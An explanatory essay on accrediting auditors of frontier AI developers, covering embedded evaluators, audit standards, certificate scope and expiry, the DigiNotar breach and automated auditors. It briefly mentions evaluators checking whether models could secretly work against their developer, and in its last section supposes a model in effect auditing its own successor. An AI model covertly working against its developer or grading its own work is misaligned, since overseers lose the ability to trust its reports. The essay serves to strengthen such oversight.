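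On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

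Suppose an Osier engineer tells Ruth Amory that managers skipped a test to meet a release date, and no document records it. Under terms like Apollo's, Marlpit could report only that Osier had declined to confirm something. Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

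These agreements are the best available evidence on whether the readiness dates for the assurance levels were realistic. It is unclear whether anyone completed a level 2 audit by the middle of 2026. By November, Apollo's agreement resembled a level 2 audit in length and in much of its access, which covers unreleased models, training data and the researchers who can explain them. But level 2 also calls for an accredited auditor, and nobody had accredited these evaluators for the work. The early 2027 date for level 3 now looks optimistic, since even METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

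The developers vet the evaluators themselves. According to Clubic, Anthropic has four requirements: deep expertise, real independence (including no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it), access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. An accreditor might well choose the same four, but would have less reason to interpret them generously. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a rule that would probably disqualify Accenture.

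METR's work depends on developers for access rather than fees, and it would lose that access if they stopped cooperating. Its *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no compensation for this work, although developers have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). Readers can at least check METR's reasoning. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* grades the major claims of an Anthropic risk report on whether the report gives enough information, whether the analysis supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. An accreditor could apply the first two criteria to METR's own reports.

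### A programme with tiers and endorsements

Brundage and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program that would examine people first and organisations second. A foundational tier would cover knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in specialities such as testing for dangerous capabilities, information security or biosecurity. An organisation would qualify through its credentialed staff and its quality management system. Governments might then buy AI only from developers audited by a qualified organisation.

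People without accreditation could still take limited roles, such as technical analysis. For example, a university virologist could design Marlpit's questions about pathogens while an accredited colleague with a biosecurity endorsement took responsibility for the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues particularly want to train academics this way because the profession is small. They estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation, including 15 to 20 at Apollo. Unless Apollo has grown since January, its team at OpenAI is about a third of its staff.

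The same arrangement could include people who recently left an AI company. They know where problems are likely to be, but a long waiting period would keep them out of the field and a short one would let them audit their friends. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them a narrow technical task on someone else's audit. A lead auditor should own no shares in the company being audited, while other team members would have to disclose theirs.

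An accredited firm could abuse its accreditation by putting its name on work that an unaccredited subcontractor did almost entirely by itself, much as Symantec's name appeared on certificates that its partners had checked. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which they say has improved results in financial auditing. A signature makes somebody answerable for the findings, but the accreditor would still need to ask who ran the tests.

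Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably seek accreditation. They know the work unusually well, but they also have an interest in requirements that their employers' staff can meet.

### What an accreditor inspects under ISO/IEC 42006

Detailed requirements already exist for one kind of AI certifier, the bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for these bodies to the general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form from NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, lists the clauses of both standards. The certifier writes beside each clause where its own documents address the requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments.

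Under the clause on selecting auditors, each one needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university education
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems
- 24 hours of training that includes auditing AI management systems
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management-system audits, in the past five years.

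The team as a whole must understand the technology and be able to trace a harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three management-system audits, normally under someone who has already carried out three audits of AI management systems. Few such people existed when the standard appeared in 2025, so information-security audits may count instead for up to two years.

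These rules suit the job of examining a company's procedures, but they would be a poor test of whether Marlpit can examine a frontier model. An accreditor that used them for frontier audits would misjudge many applicants. It could accept a computer-security auditor with one year of work on customer-service chatbots, but it would have to reject a researcher who has never audited a management system, even one who has spent six years finding dangerous capabilities in models.

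The rules on impartiality would transfer better. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or "assessment". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information. It may not outsource under the general standard's rules, so it could not hand audits to a partner firm.

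The standard also requires the client to report, before the audit, any relevant records that it will not show because they are confidential. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit will not take place until the two agree on access. Under a similar rule, an embedded evaluator would have to refuse an assignment if material essential to its conclusion was off limits.

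One clause requires the certifier to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This might keep out small firms, because a frontier developer can have a turnover of billions of dollars, and a thirty-person firm may not find suitable cover at a price it can afford. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry that lawsuits could lead auditors to avoid the riskiest systems.

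The form covers only a review of documents. A certifier can have an excellent policy on conflicts of interest and not follow it, so accreditors usually also visit its offices and watch its auditors at work. Auditors will probably be more careful than usual when they know an assessor is watching.

### Certified auditors who reported false readings

Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat certified the auditors of polluting factories. Each audit team had four members with specified scientific or engineering degrees and had to renew its certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. An auditor could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

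Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with Gujarat's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around the state's two largest cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. The others carried on as before. For plants under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
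2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings more closely earned more.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but when engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent did. The auditors had reported almost three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, where a reading looks plausible and attracts no attention. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit under the old rules, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors probably hadn't taken all the measurements.

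Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Plants then polluted less, especially the dirtiest ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports an average reduction of 28 per cent.

The difference was not due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the researchers still found an effect on reported pollution when they compared each firm with itself. The same certified firm reported more honestly when someone other than the company it audited chose it, paid it and checked its work. An AI accreditor could therefore test Marlpit's skill perfectly and still receive false reports from it.

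Duflo and colleagues introduced all parts of the package together except the accuracy bonus, so they can't say which part mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, for example, a plant could bribe an auditor however much the central fund paid. Gujarat adopted only some of the parts. Since 2015 it has used software to assign auditors at random across the state, for a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the regulator had still not introduced repeat checks on site. The experiment therefore can't show whether the statewide version works.

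### Would it work with six developers?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from textile mills in relevant ways. Suppose there are six frontier developers and four auditors capable of a level 2 audit. Random assignment would still help, because a reputation for leniency would no longer bring in work. But a draw could send biologists to examine a developer whose main risk is hacking. Each draw would have to be limited to auditors with the right endorsement, and some specialities may have only one. An auditor's staff might also hope for a job at any of the six developers, which would give them a reason to be lenient with whichever one they drew.

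Repeat checks may work better than they did in Gujarat, at least for some tests. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that Marlpit tested. If Marlpit reports that the model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests, a second team can send the same 100 requests to that copy, several times if its answers vary. A judgement about whether Osier's managers take safety seriously can't be checked this way, because two honest teams could interview the same people and disagree.

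Central payment should transfer most easily because it needs no minimum number of auditors or developers. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in the Illinois bill. Repeating a fifth of the work might add $200,000. If developers paid these sums into a common fund and someone else chose the auditor, no developer could threaten to withhold next year's fee.

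Under California's SB 813, the assessed company pays the auditor. The bill bans payment that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. Environmental auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive. The California agency could at least require designated auditors to keep their test materials so that another team can repeat a sample of the tests.

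Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is so little evidence about the alternatives, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They are interested in insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk and so have reason to want accurate audits. Relying on insurers is promising for ordinary accidents, but an insurer's loss stops at the limit of its policy, and the harm from a stolen model might exceed that limit. A fund that a regulator administers would be a better way to pay for audits of the worst risks.

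All of these reforms may have a limited effect in California because no developer there has to undergo an audit. If audits became more honest, some developers might stop commissioning them. In Gujarat, plants cleaned up because honest reports reached a regulator that could cut off a polluting plant's electricity and water. The regulator had disconnected about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

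### Who should accredit?

A state agency has legal authority. California's Government Operations Agency will be able to suspend designated auditors, and it answers to an elected governor. But few civil servants have ever tested a frontier model, so the agency will need advice from people who work, or hope to work, for auditors or developers. Several of the largest developers are also based in California, and a governor who feared they would leave could appoint officials who require very little of auditors.

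After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the PCAOB in 2002. This non-profit corporation decides which auditors may audit public companies, inspects the auditors' work and can fine them. Brundage and colleagues prefer this model for AI because such a body can pay more than a government department, while the government keeps final approval of its standards. The body could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat.

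An audit firm can also compromise its supervisor's inspections. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, fined the audit firm KPMG $50 million, partly because it had hired former PCAOB staff and used secret lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. AI auditing is a much smaller field, so most inspectors would know the people they inspected. Brundage and colleagues propose putting many outsiders on the board of the AI audit supervisor and letting several governments appoint and remove its members. This should help keep the board independent, but junior inspectors would still be hoping for jobs at the firms they inspect.

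National accreditation bodies already exist and recognise one another's decisions, so an auditor could earn accreditation once and work in many countries. They are the natural choice for certifiers of management systems, and NABCB has its form ready. They are less convincing for frontier audits because their assessors mostly know procedures. Accreditation bodies also earn fees from the organisations they accredit, which gives them a reason to keep those customers. If every country accepts every other country's accreditations, a certifier that can choose where to apply will look for the most lenient accreditor. The European rule that an auditor must normally apply in its home country prevents this within the Union but not worldwide.

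Governments could also do the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It doesn't need a developer's fee, and a government body can draw on secret intelligence about likely attackers. But a government that wants a developer's investment, or uses its models, may prefer not to hear that the models are unsafe. Governments seldom publish their assessments, although the UK institute publishes more than most.

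Separate bodies could share this work. In Gujarat, the colleges that repeated the measurements were not allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no customers to protect there. For AI, a body like the PCAOB could accredit auditors, assign them and pay them from the common fund, while a public institute repeated a sample of their tests. A developer that wanted a lenient result would then have to influence two organisations with different staff and funding. The United States would need new legislation for this, and until it passes, designation by a state agency is probably the strongest check available there.

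### Accrediting before the science is settled

Researchers do not yet agree on how to test a frontier model, and some doubt that current tests show very much. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

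If an accreditor approves auditors now, it will also have to approve today's methods. Approved firms will have invested in those methods and will sit on the committees that revise the standards. Developers will cite an accredited audit as proof that they have done enough, and a newcomer with a better test may struggle to get approval because the test doesn't match the old one. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association evaluators founded in December 2025, already has a first standard, AEF-1. Its founding members include METR and Transluce, both of which now work inside OpenAI.

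This objection is strong against general accreditation of a firm as competent to audit frontier AI. As in the dispute over California's registry, it has little force against rules of conduct, such as AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest and payment that depends on the result. Waiting is also risky because developers are already choosing evaluators by their own criteria, and those evaluators' methods could become the standard even without an accreditor.

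An accreditor could limit the damage by approving auditors only for tasks on which it can measure their performance. It might give several firms the same practice model with hidden faults, or the same evidence about a developer, and compare their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would like someone to track agreement between auditors as one measure of quality. If competent firms reach opposite conclusions about whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, the accreditor should not yet endorse auditors for that judgement. It could still accredit the same firms to test computer security, where the profession is older and a successful break-in is hard to dispute.

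Agreement alone would not be enough, because several firms can share the same mistake. The hidden faults help catch such mistakes, as long as the accreditor keeps inventing new faults. Every accreditation should also expire after a year or two, so that a firm has to pass a current test to renew it. Marlpit would find this expensive, and might reasonably ask for a lower renewal fee.

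## What does a developer's certificate cover, and when should it lapse?

Suppose Marlpit, an accredited auditor, has finished auditing the developer Osier. The certificate it issues could cover Osier's management system, its safety practices as a whole, one of its models, or one product built on that model. A hospital group that reads "certified" on Osier's website may not notice which of these the certificate covers, and could draw a false conclusion from it even if the certificate is accurate.

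### How a true certificate misleads

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a company correctly and someone then treats the result as a verdict on the whole company.

A management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, covers only a developer's procedures. Suppose Osier held all nine of its required pre-release risk reviews last year, but at the ninth, managers read a warning that its newest model invents drug doses and approved the release anyway. The certifier could correctly confirm that all nine reviews took place, but the hospital group would be wrong to conclude from this that the model is safe.

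A certificate for all of Osier's safety practices would require a wider audit of its models, computing hardware, security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues think frontier auditors should mainly work at this level, because many risks arise from the way a company's parts interact. But an auditor covering a whole company can test only a sample of its products. Marlpit could truthfully report that Osier guards well against large-scale harm, even if Marlpit had never tested the assistant that the hospitals use to write discharge summaries.

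A model certificate might state that one version of Osier's model refuses to help make a pathogen. Osier could still have a dangerous model, since developers keep many versions, including research models that outsiders never see. Products built on the certified model could also be unsafe, because a model that refuses a request in a chat window may still do harm when other software lets it take many steps in a row.

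The hospital group would learn most from a certificate that covers the discharge-summary assistant itself, including the filters, instructions and tools that Osier had built around the model on the day of the test. If Osier loosens a filter in June, a certificate from May no longer describes the product in use. The certificate also would not show that Osier's model weights are safe from theft.

EU law already treats two of these subjects separately. An article of the AI Act, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), requires notified bodies to tell one another which quality-management approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn, and to do the same for certificates based on a system's technical documentation. If a developer fails with one certifier, the next may therefore already know.

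### What to write on the certificate

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes a draft report template in which the auditor lists the date of the review, the people interviewed and the material examined. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should state their assumptions and the conditions under which they hold, and should lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A certificate that followed both suggestions might look like this.

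**Illustration only: an invented certificate**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Osier's discharge-summary assistant, release 4.2, as configured on 3 March |
| Not covered | Osier's other products and internal models; security of the model weights |
| Strength | AI Assurance Level 1 |
| Evidence | 1,200 test records; interviews with six named staff; a list of documents |
| Withheld | Training logs |
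| Assumptions | The hospitals receive the same release that Marlpit tested; Osier's list of tools is complete |
| Valid while | Records are in English; a clinician reads every summary; Osier adds no tool and does not replace the model |
| Ends | 3 September, or earlier if a condition fails |

The validity conditions are the hardest part to write. A certificate that lapsed after any "material change" would leave Osier to decide what counted as material, while one that lapsed after any change at all might last less than two weeks, because developers constantly adjust their products. Marlpit could instead list which changes end the certificate and which only require a new test. If Osier adjusted a filter, Marlpit's software could rerun the test on the 1,200 records overnight, and the certificate would continue if the error rate stayed below a stated limit.

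The first assumption is also a weak point. Without technical proof that the deployed model is the audited one, it rests on Osier's word.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a summary and reserve the full report for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. Keeping security details out of the summary is reasonable, but it should include the rows on what Marlpit did not cover and what Osier withheld, because Osier has the most to gain from leaving them out.

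### A rating that follows the weakest stage

Kim and colleagues also propose a way to rate an AI system. The auditor divides the system's life into five stages and marks several subcategories in each, once for the process and once for the outcome. The marks are lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. A stage then gets one of four ratings:

- 1 if the auditor lacked the access to mark any one of the subcategories
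- 2 if the lowest mark is lagging, meaning the stage falls short of baseline expectations
- 3 if the lowest mark is basic
- 4 if every mark is intermediate or better.

The whole system receives the rating of its lowest stage. Suppose Marlpit applies this rule to the discharge-summary assistant.

**Illustration only: invented ratings**

| Stage | Lowest mark | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and problem formulation | Intermediate | 4 |
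| Data collection and processing | Basic | 3 |
| Statistical modelling | Intermediate | 4 |
| Testing and validation | None possible, because Osier withheld its test records | 1 |
| Deployment and monitoring | Basic | 3 |
| **Whole system** | | **1** |

Under the weakest-stage rule, the assistant gets a 1 for inadequate access, because nobody outside Osier had seen how it was tested. Averaging the stage scores would have given it a 3, the rating for a system that meets baseline expectations.

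Suppose Osier then hands over the records, and they show that it drew conclusions its tests did not support. Marlpit marks that subcategory as lagging, so the ratings of the stage and the whole system rise to 2. Revealing the failure has improved Osier's rating. The scheme's best feature is that a developer can never get a better rating by hiding a bad result. If Osier repeats the tests properly and earns a basic mark, the system's rating rises to 3.

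The rule is also harsh, because one lagging mark holds the whole system at 2 and an auditor gives 82 marks across the template's 41 subcategories. If an auditor had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly giving each mark as lagging, a sound system would fail about 56 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁸²). The subcategories also count equally, so poor paperwork lowers the rating as much as having no plan for switching off a harmful model. Marlpit should therefore publish the stage ratings, as the template provides, and let Osier contest factual errors before publication.

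Kim and colleagues have tested the scheme only lightly. They applied it to a company's retired document-tagging tool and to a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They also interviewed six experts. They call their evidence exploratory and leave it to longer studies to test whether the ratings lead to better systems. The scheme also rates a single system, so a rating of 4 for the hospital assistant would not apply to Osier.

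### Four ways to end a certificate

| Method | What sets it off | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | A date | Nobody, as long as readers check the date | A bad certificate lasts until then |
| Event trigger | A listed event, such as a new model, a serious incident or a new owner | Whoever learns of it first, usually the developer | The developer may keep quiet |
| Suspension | A credible doubt | The certifier, which can later lift it | A false alarm still costs the developer customers |
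| Revocation | A confirmed fault | The certifier, then every relying party | Relying parties may not find out |

The same event can affect some of Osier's certificates and not others. If Osier trains a new model, its management-system certificate can remain valid because the procedures have not changed. The old model's certificate also remains accurate, but it does not cover the new model. The product certificate should lapse when Osier puts the new model into the product. An auditor should review the company-wide certificate if the new model is much more capable than the models examined for it.

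A change of ownership should trigger a review of the two certificates that cover the company, even though the model's behaviour stays the same, because the new owner may cut the safety team or own shares in Marlpit. After a serious incident, such as a summary that contains a fatal dose, Marlpit should suspend the product certificate and find out whether the company's procedures also failed.

Brundage and colleagues would set the timing of each review by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the behaviour of deployed systems continuously. Event triggers are the most precise of the four methods, but they usually depend on the developer to report its own problems, so a fixed expiry date is still necessary.

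### Why web certificates are getting shorter

Web certificates once lasted a very long time. Helme's *Cryptographic Agility Part 1*, by a British security researcher, notes that before July 2012 there was no defined limit, and some certificates lasted nine or ten years. The first limit was 60 months. By 2025 it was 398 days, and in April of that year the CA/Browser Forum voted for much shorter periods. Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming* gives the schedule:

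- 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026
- 100 days from 15 March 2027
- 47 days from 15 March 2029.

All four browser makers that voted were in favour, along with 25 certificate issuers. Five issuers abstained and none voted against.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. Revocation is supposed to deal with this. A browser can download the issuer's list of revoked certificates or query the issuer's server about a particular one. But a single page may load material from dozens of addresses, each with its own certificate. Some servers respond slowly or not at all, and the browser may then give up on the check. The queries can also compromise privacy by revealing to an issuer which sites someone visits. Issuers are often late as well. The rules have always required them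 to revoke some kinds of faulty certificate within 24 hours, but the ballot acknowledges that they do not consistently do so.

Every browser can check a certificate's expiry date without contacting another server. If a thief copies a website's key at a random moment and nobody notices, the certificate stays usable for half its lifetime on average, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and less than 24 days for a 47-day one.

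TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, thought 47 days was too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's warning that websites unable to automate their renewals might give up encrypted connections altogether. The problem is worse for AI certificates, because software can renew a web certificate in seconds, while even a level 1 audit takes weeks and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. If Osier had to commission an audit every 47 days, and no law required it to hold a certificate, it would probably let the certificate lapse.

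The web's rules suggest a way around this by letting an issuer reuse one identity check for several certificates. Marlpit could audit Osier once a year and issue a signed certificate that lasts a week. Its software would renew the certificate each Monday unless a validity condition had failed or someone had recorded an incident. If Marlpit stopped renewing it, the hospital group's software would find the certificate expired within seven days, even if nobody had told the hospitals of a problem.

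### Forty days of silence at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served ministries, notaries and ordinary websites. *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated DigiNotar's collapse, dates the first break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder managed to issue false certificates on 10 July. A routine check that should have caught them was not working until 19 July.

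DigiNotar's staff then revoked the false certificates they could find and hired a security firm. On 28 July they discovered that someone in Iran had checked the status of one of the false certificates. They told neither the browser makers nor the public, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the break-in.

They had missed a certificate for google.com, which attackers actively used from 4 to 29 August, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). People in Iran who tried to open Gmail could reach a copy that recorded their passwords, while their browsers showed a secure connection. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95 per cent in Iran, and warned that this was only a rough guide to the number of people.

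Fox-IT could count the addresses because the victims' browsers had checked the certificate's status with DigiNotar's server. The server rejected only revoked certificates, and DigiNotar had not revoked this one. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to approve only certificates on a list of known good ones. A register of AI certificates should approve only listed certificates from the start.

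DigiNotar kept its breach secret for forty days after discovering it. The breach became public on 28 August because Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, blocked the page for a Gmail user in Iran, who posted the warning on a Google forum.

Mozilla removed the certificate issuer DigiNotar from its software within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had not notified Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Earlier that year, an intruder had also obtained false certificates from another issuer, Comodo. Mozilla blocked those certificates but kept trusting Comodo, which had reported the problem immediately. One reader of Mozilla's post argued that removing Comodo would only teach issuers to hide their mistakes. Another replied that Comodo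 had promised to fix this kind of fault before. Prompt reporting seems to me a good reason for leniency after a first failure, but a much weaker one after a second.

The removal hurt many people who had done nothing wrong. DigiNotar's customers had paid about a thousand euros for a certificate, according to a Mozilla engineer, and now had to replace it. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted DigiNotar's certificates for government websites. Fox-IT then found that the intruder had also compromised the server behind those certificates, and on 3 September the government withdrew its assurance. Computerwoche's *Hackers steal SSL certificates for CIA, MI6, Mossad* reported that the Dutch interior minister told citizens not to log in to government websites until the certificates had been replaced. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

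Nobody could separate DigiNotar's good certificates from the bad ones, so its honest customers could not be spared. The intruder had tampered with the logs, which DigiNotar kept on the same servers that issued the certificates. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more. Using a cut-off date to accept or reject certificates by issue date would also have been unsafe, because the intruder might have been able to make certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as real ones. Chrome could later use a cut-off date for Symantec's certificates because independent public logs had recorded them since June 2016.

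### When the auditor loses its accreditation

Suppose an accreditor withdraws Marlpit's accreditation while twelve of its certificates are still in force. The EU AI Act's *Article 36* covers a similar case, a notified body that closes or loses its status. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, certificates can last nine months after a withdrawal under certain conditions, but not if the body "unduly issued" them. The same copy says that when an authority suspends a body that can't support its existing certificates, the developer has three months to confirm that another body has temporarily taken over. If a body closes by choice, its certificates may stay valid for nine months if another notified body accepts responsibility in writing and fully reassesses the systems in that time, according to the text on myctrl.tools.

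The DigiNotar case helps show which certificates those are. It matters why Marlpit lost its accreditation, and whether anyone can check its past work using evidence Marlpit did not control.

| Why Marlpit lost its accreditation | Its past certificates | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| It closed, or key staff left | Stand until they expire, for nine months at most | Another auditor takes over monitoring at once and completes a full audit before the deadline |
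| It lacked skill in one field | Stand, except those in that field, which become provisional | Another auditor repeats a sample of the tests, and all of them if the sample fails |
| It falsified results, but others hold copies of the evidence | False ones end at once; the rest become provisional | Another auditor works through the stored evidence |
| It falsified results, and only its own records exist | Nobody should rely on any of them | Full new audits, starting where a failure would do most harm |

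The accreditor should choose the new auditor. The European text leaves the developer to confirm a replacement after an auditor's suspension, which gives the developer a chance to find a lenient one. Marlpit's insurance or a common fund should pay for the new audit, since an honest developer has already paid for one. The public register should show whether a certificate ended because the developer failed or because its auditor did.

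Nine months may be too short when there are few auditors. If three other firms could each fit in one extra audit every three months, they would finish nine of the twelve by the deadline, and three developers would lose their certificates because no firm had time to audit them. The accreditor could extend the deadline for low-risk products, but not for certificates in the last row of the table.

### Suspending a developer that hospitals depend on

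Under the AI Act, an authority that doubts a notified body must investigate quickly and let the body respond before it restricts, suspends or withdraws the designation, according to a summary of *Article 36*. California's AB 1405 likewise requires notice before the agency removes an auditor from its register. A hearing protects honest firms, but the Gmail attack was already under way when DigiNotar's concealed breach became public, and each day spent on a hearing would have exposed more people.

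A reader of Mozilla's post complained that the company had acted as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's software and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. That answer is fair from one browser maker among several, but it would not be fair from a state agency, because a developer can't choose another state register.

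As a rough rule, an agency should suspend before holding a hearing if the chance that the allegation is true, multiplied by the daily harm if it is, exceeds the daily cost of suspending. Suppose that switching off Osier's assistant would cost hospitals $200,000 a day, and that a faulty assistant would do $2 million of harm a day. The agency should then suspend if it thinks the allegation has more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. Suspending Marlpit's login to the model weights might cost only $5,000 a day in idle staff, while a thief with that login could do $50 million of damage in a day, so the agency should suspend if the chance exceeds 1 in 10,000. Nobody knows these figures in advance, but the gap between the two cases is wide enough that an agency should cut off access on little more than suspicion and require stronger evidence to suspend a product in use.

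The agency could let one officer suspend a certificate for fourteen days, with written reasons. A panel without that officer would hear the developer within that time, and the suspension would end unless the panel confirmed it. Meanwhile, the register would list the certificate as "suspended, hearing pending" so that readers did not mistake an allegation for a finding.

A certificate can also be suspended without switching off the product that day. Osier could stop signing up new hospitals at once, while existing ones kept the assistant for a few weeks and had a second clinician check every summary. The Dutch authorities did something similar when they withdrew their trust in DigiNotar on 3 September. The government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some of its own for longer after adding security measures. The earlier exemption in Firefox is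 a warning, though, because the government had asked for it based on an assessment that it withdrew within days. Customers' dependence on a product is a reason to give them time to leave, but it doesn't show that the product is safe.

The deadline should also depend on the fault. In 2019 the Dutch issuer KPN learned that its certificates from the previous two and a half years might break a technical rule about serial numbers. According to Mozilla's record, many government bodies used them, including the national ID system. Replacing them in a hurry could have locked people out of public services over a fault that no one was known to have exploited. A single deadline for both this case and DigiNotar's would either disrupt services needlessly or leave people exposed to an attack.

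The Dutch government could replace DigiNotar's certificates in weeks because other companies sold much the same thing. A hospital that has built its discharge process around Osier's assistant may have no such substitute. Its contract should therefore name a fallback, even if that is only a clinician with a template, and the hospital should test the fallback before it needs it.

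## Can an AI system be the certified party, and what would its certificate name?

The certificate for Osier's discharge-summary assistant describes an AI system, but Osier applied for it and is responsible if the description is false. Certifying an AI system as a product raises no new legal question. Certifiers already do this for lifts, where the product isn't the applicant either.

An AI system that does the auditing is a harder case. Suppose Marlpit builds an automated auditor called Teasel by downloading the weights of a freely available language model, writing instructions for it, and connecting it to tools that query other companies' models. Teasel generates test questions, runs them, grades the answers and drafts the report. After a year, Marlpit's staff do little more than read the drafts. An accreditor that examined only the staff would be testing people who no longer do the work.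 The same can happen at a developer, where AI systems may write and run many of the experiments behind a new model.

### Could Teasel register in California?

Under SB 813, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, an AI auditor is "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation" that conducts a covered audit for someone else. AB 1405's enacted definition, in CalMatters' copy, names only persons, partnerships and corporations that do such assessments for others. Neither mentions software. Both laws are in the state's Government Code, which has a general definition of "person". According to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), that definition "includes" firms, associations, limited liability companies and similar bodies. "Includes" usually leaves a list open, but everything on this one is a human being or an organisation. Teasel almost certainly can't register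 or seek designation in its own name.

Marlpit can do both, and neither law specifies how much of the work Marlpit's people must do themselves. Someone could form a corporation, appoint herself its only director and approve whatever Teasel writes, and the corporation would meet both definitions.

AB 1405's conduct rules offer more protection. A registered auditor must ensure that the "individuals assigned" to an audit collectively have the knowledge and skill it needs. A court would probably read this as requiring a qualified human, though a lawyer for the one-director corporation might argue that the rule applies to nobody if only software performs the audit. Legislators are unlikely to have meant to waive competence for the firms with the least human oversight, and in 2022 a US appeals court read "individual" in patent law to mean a human being and refused to let an AI system be named as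 an inventor. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an applicant engages "personnel with sufficient technical expertise". That also suggests humans, but the agency can decide how many are enough.

AB 1405's rule that an auditor may not evaluate its own work also fits automated auditors badly. Suppose Marlpit had built Teasel on Osier's current model and used it to audit Osier's next one, which other copies of the current model had helped develop. The rule would not stop Marlpit, which designed nothing at Osier, even though the current model would in effect be evaluating its own work. The agency could close this gap by making auditors disclose which models their tools run on.

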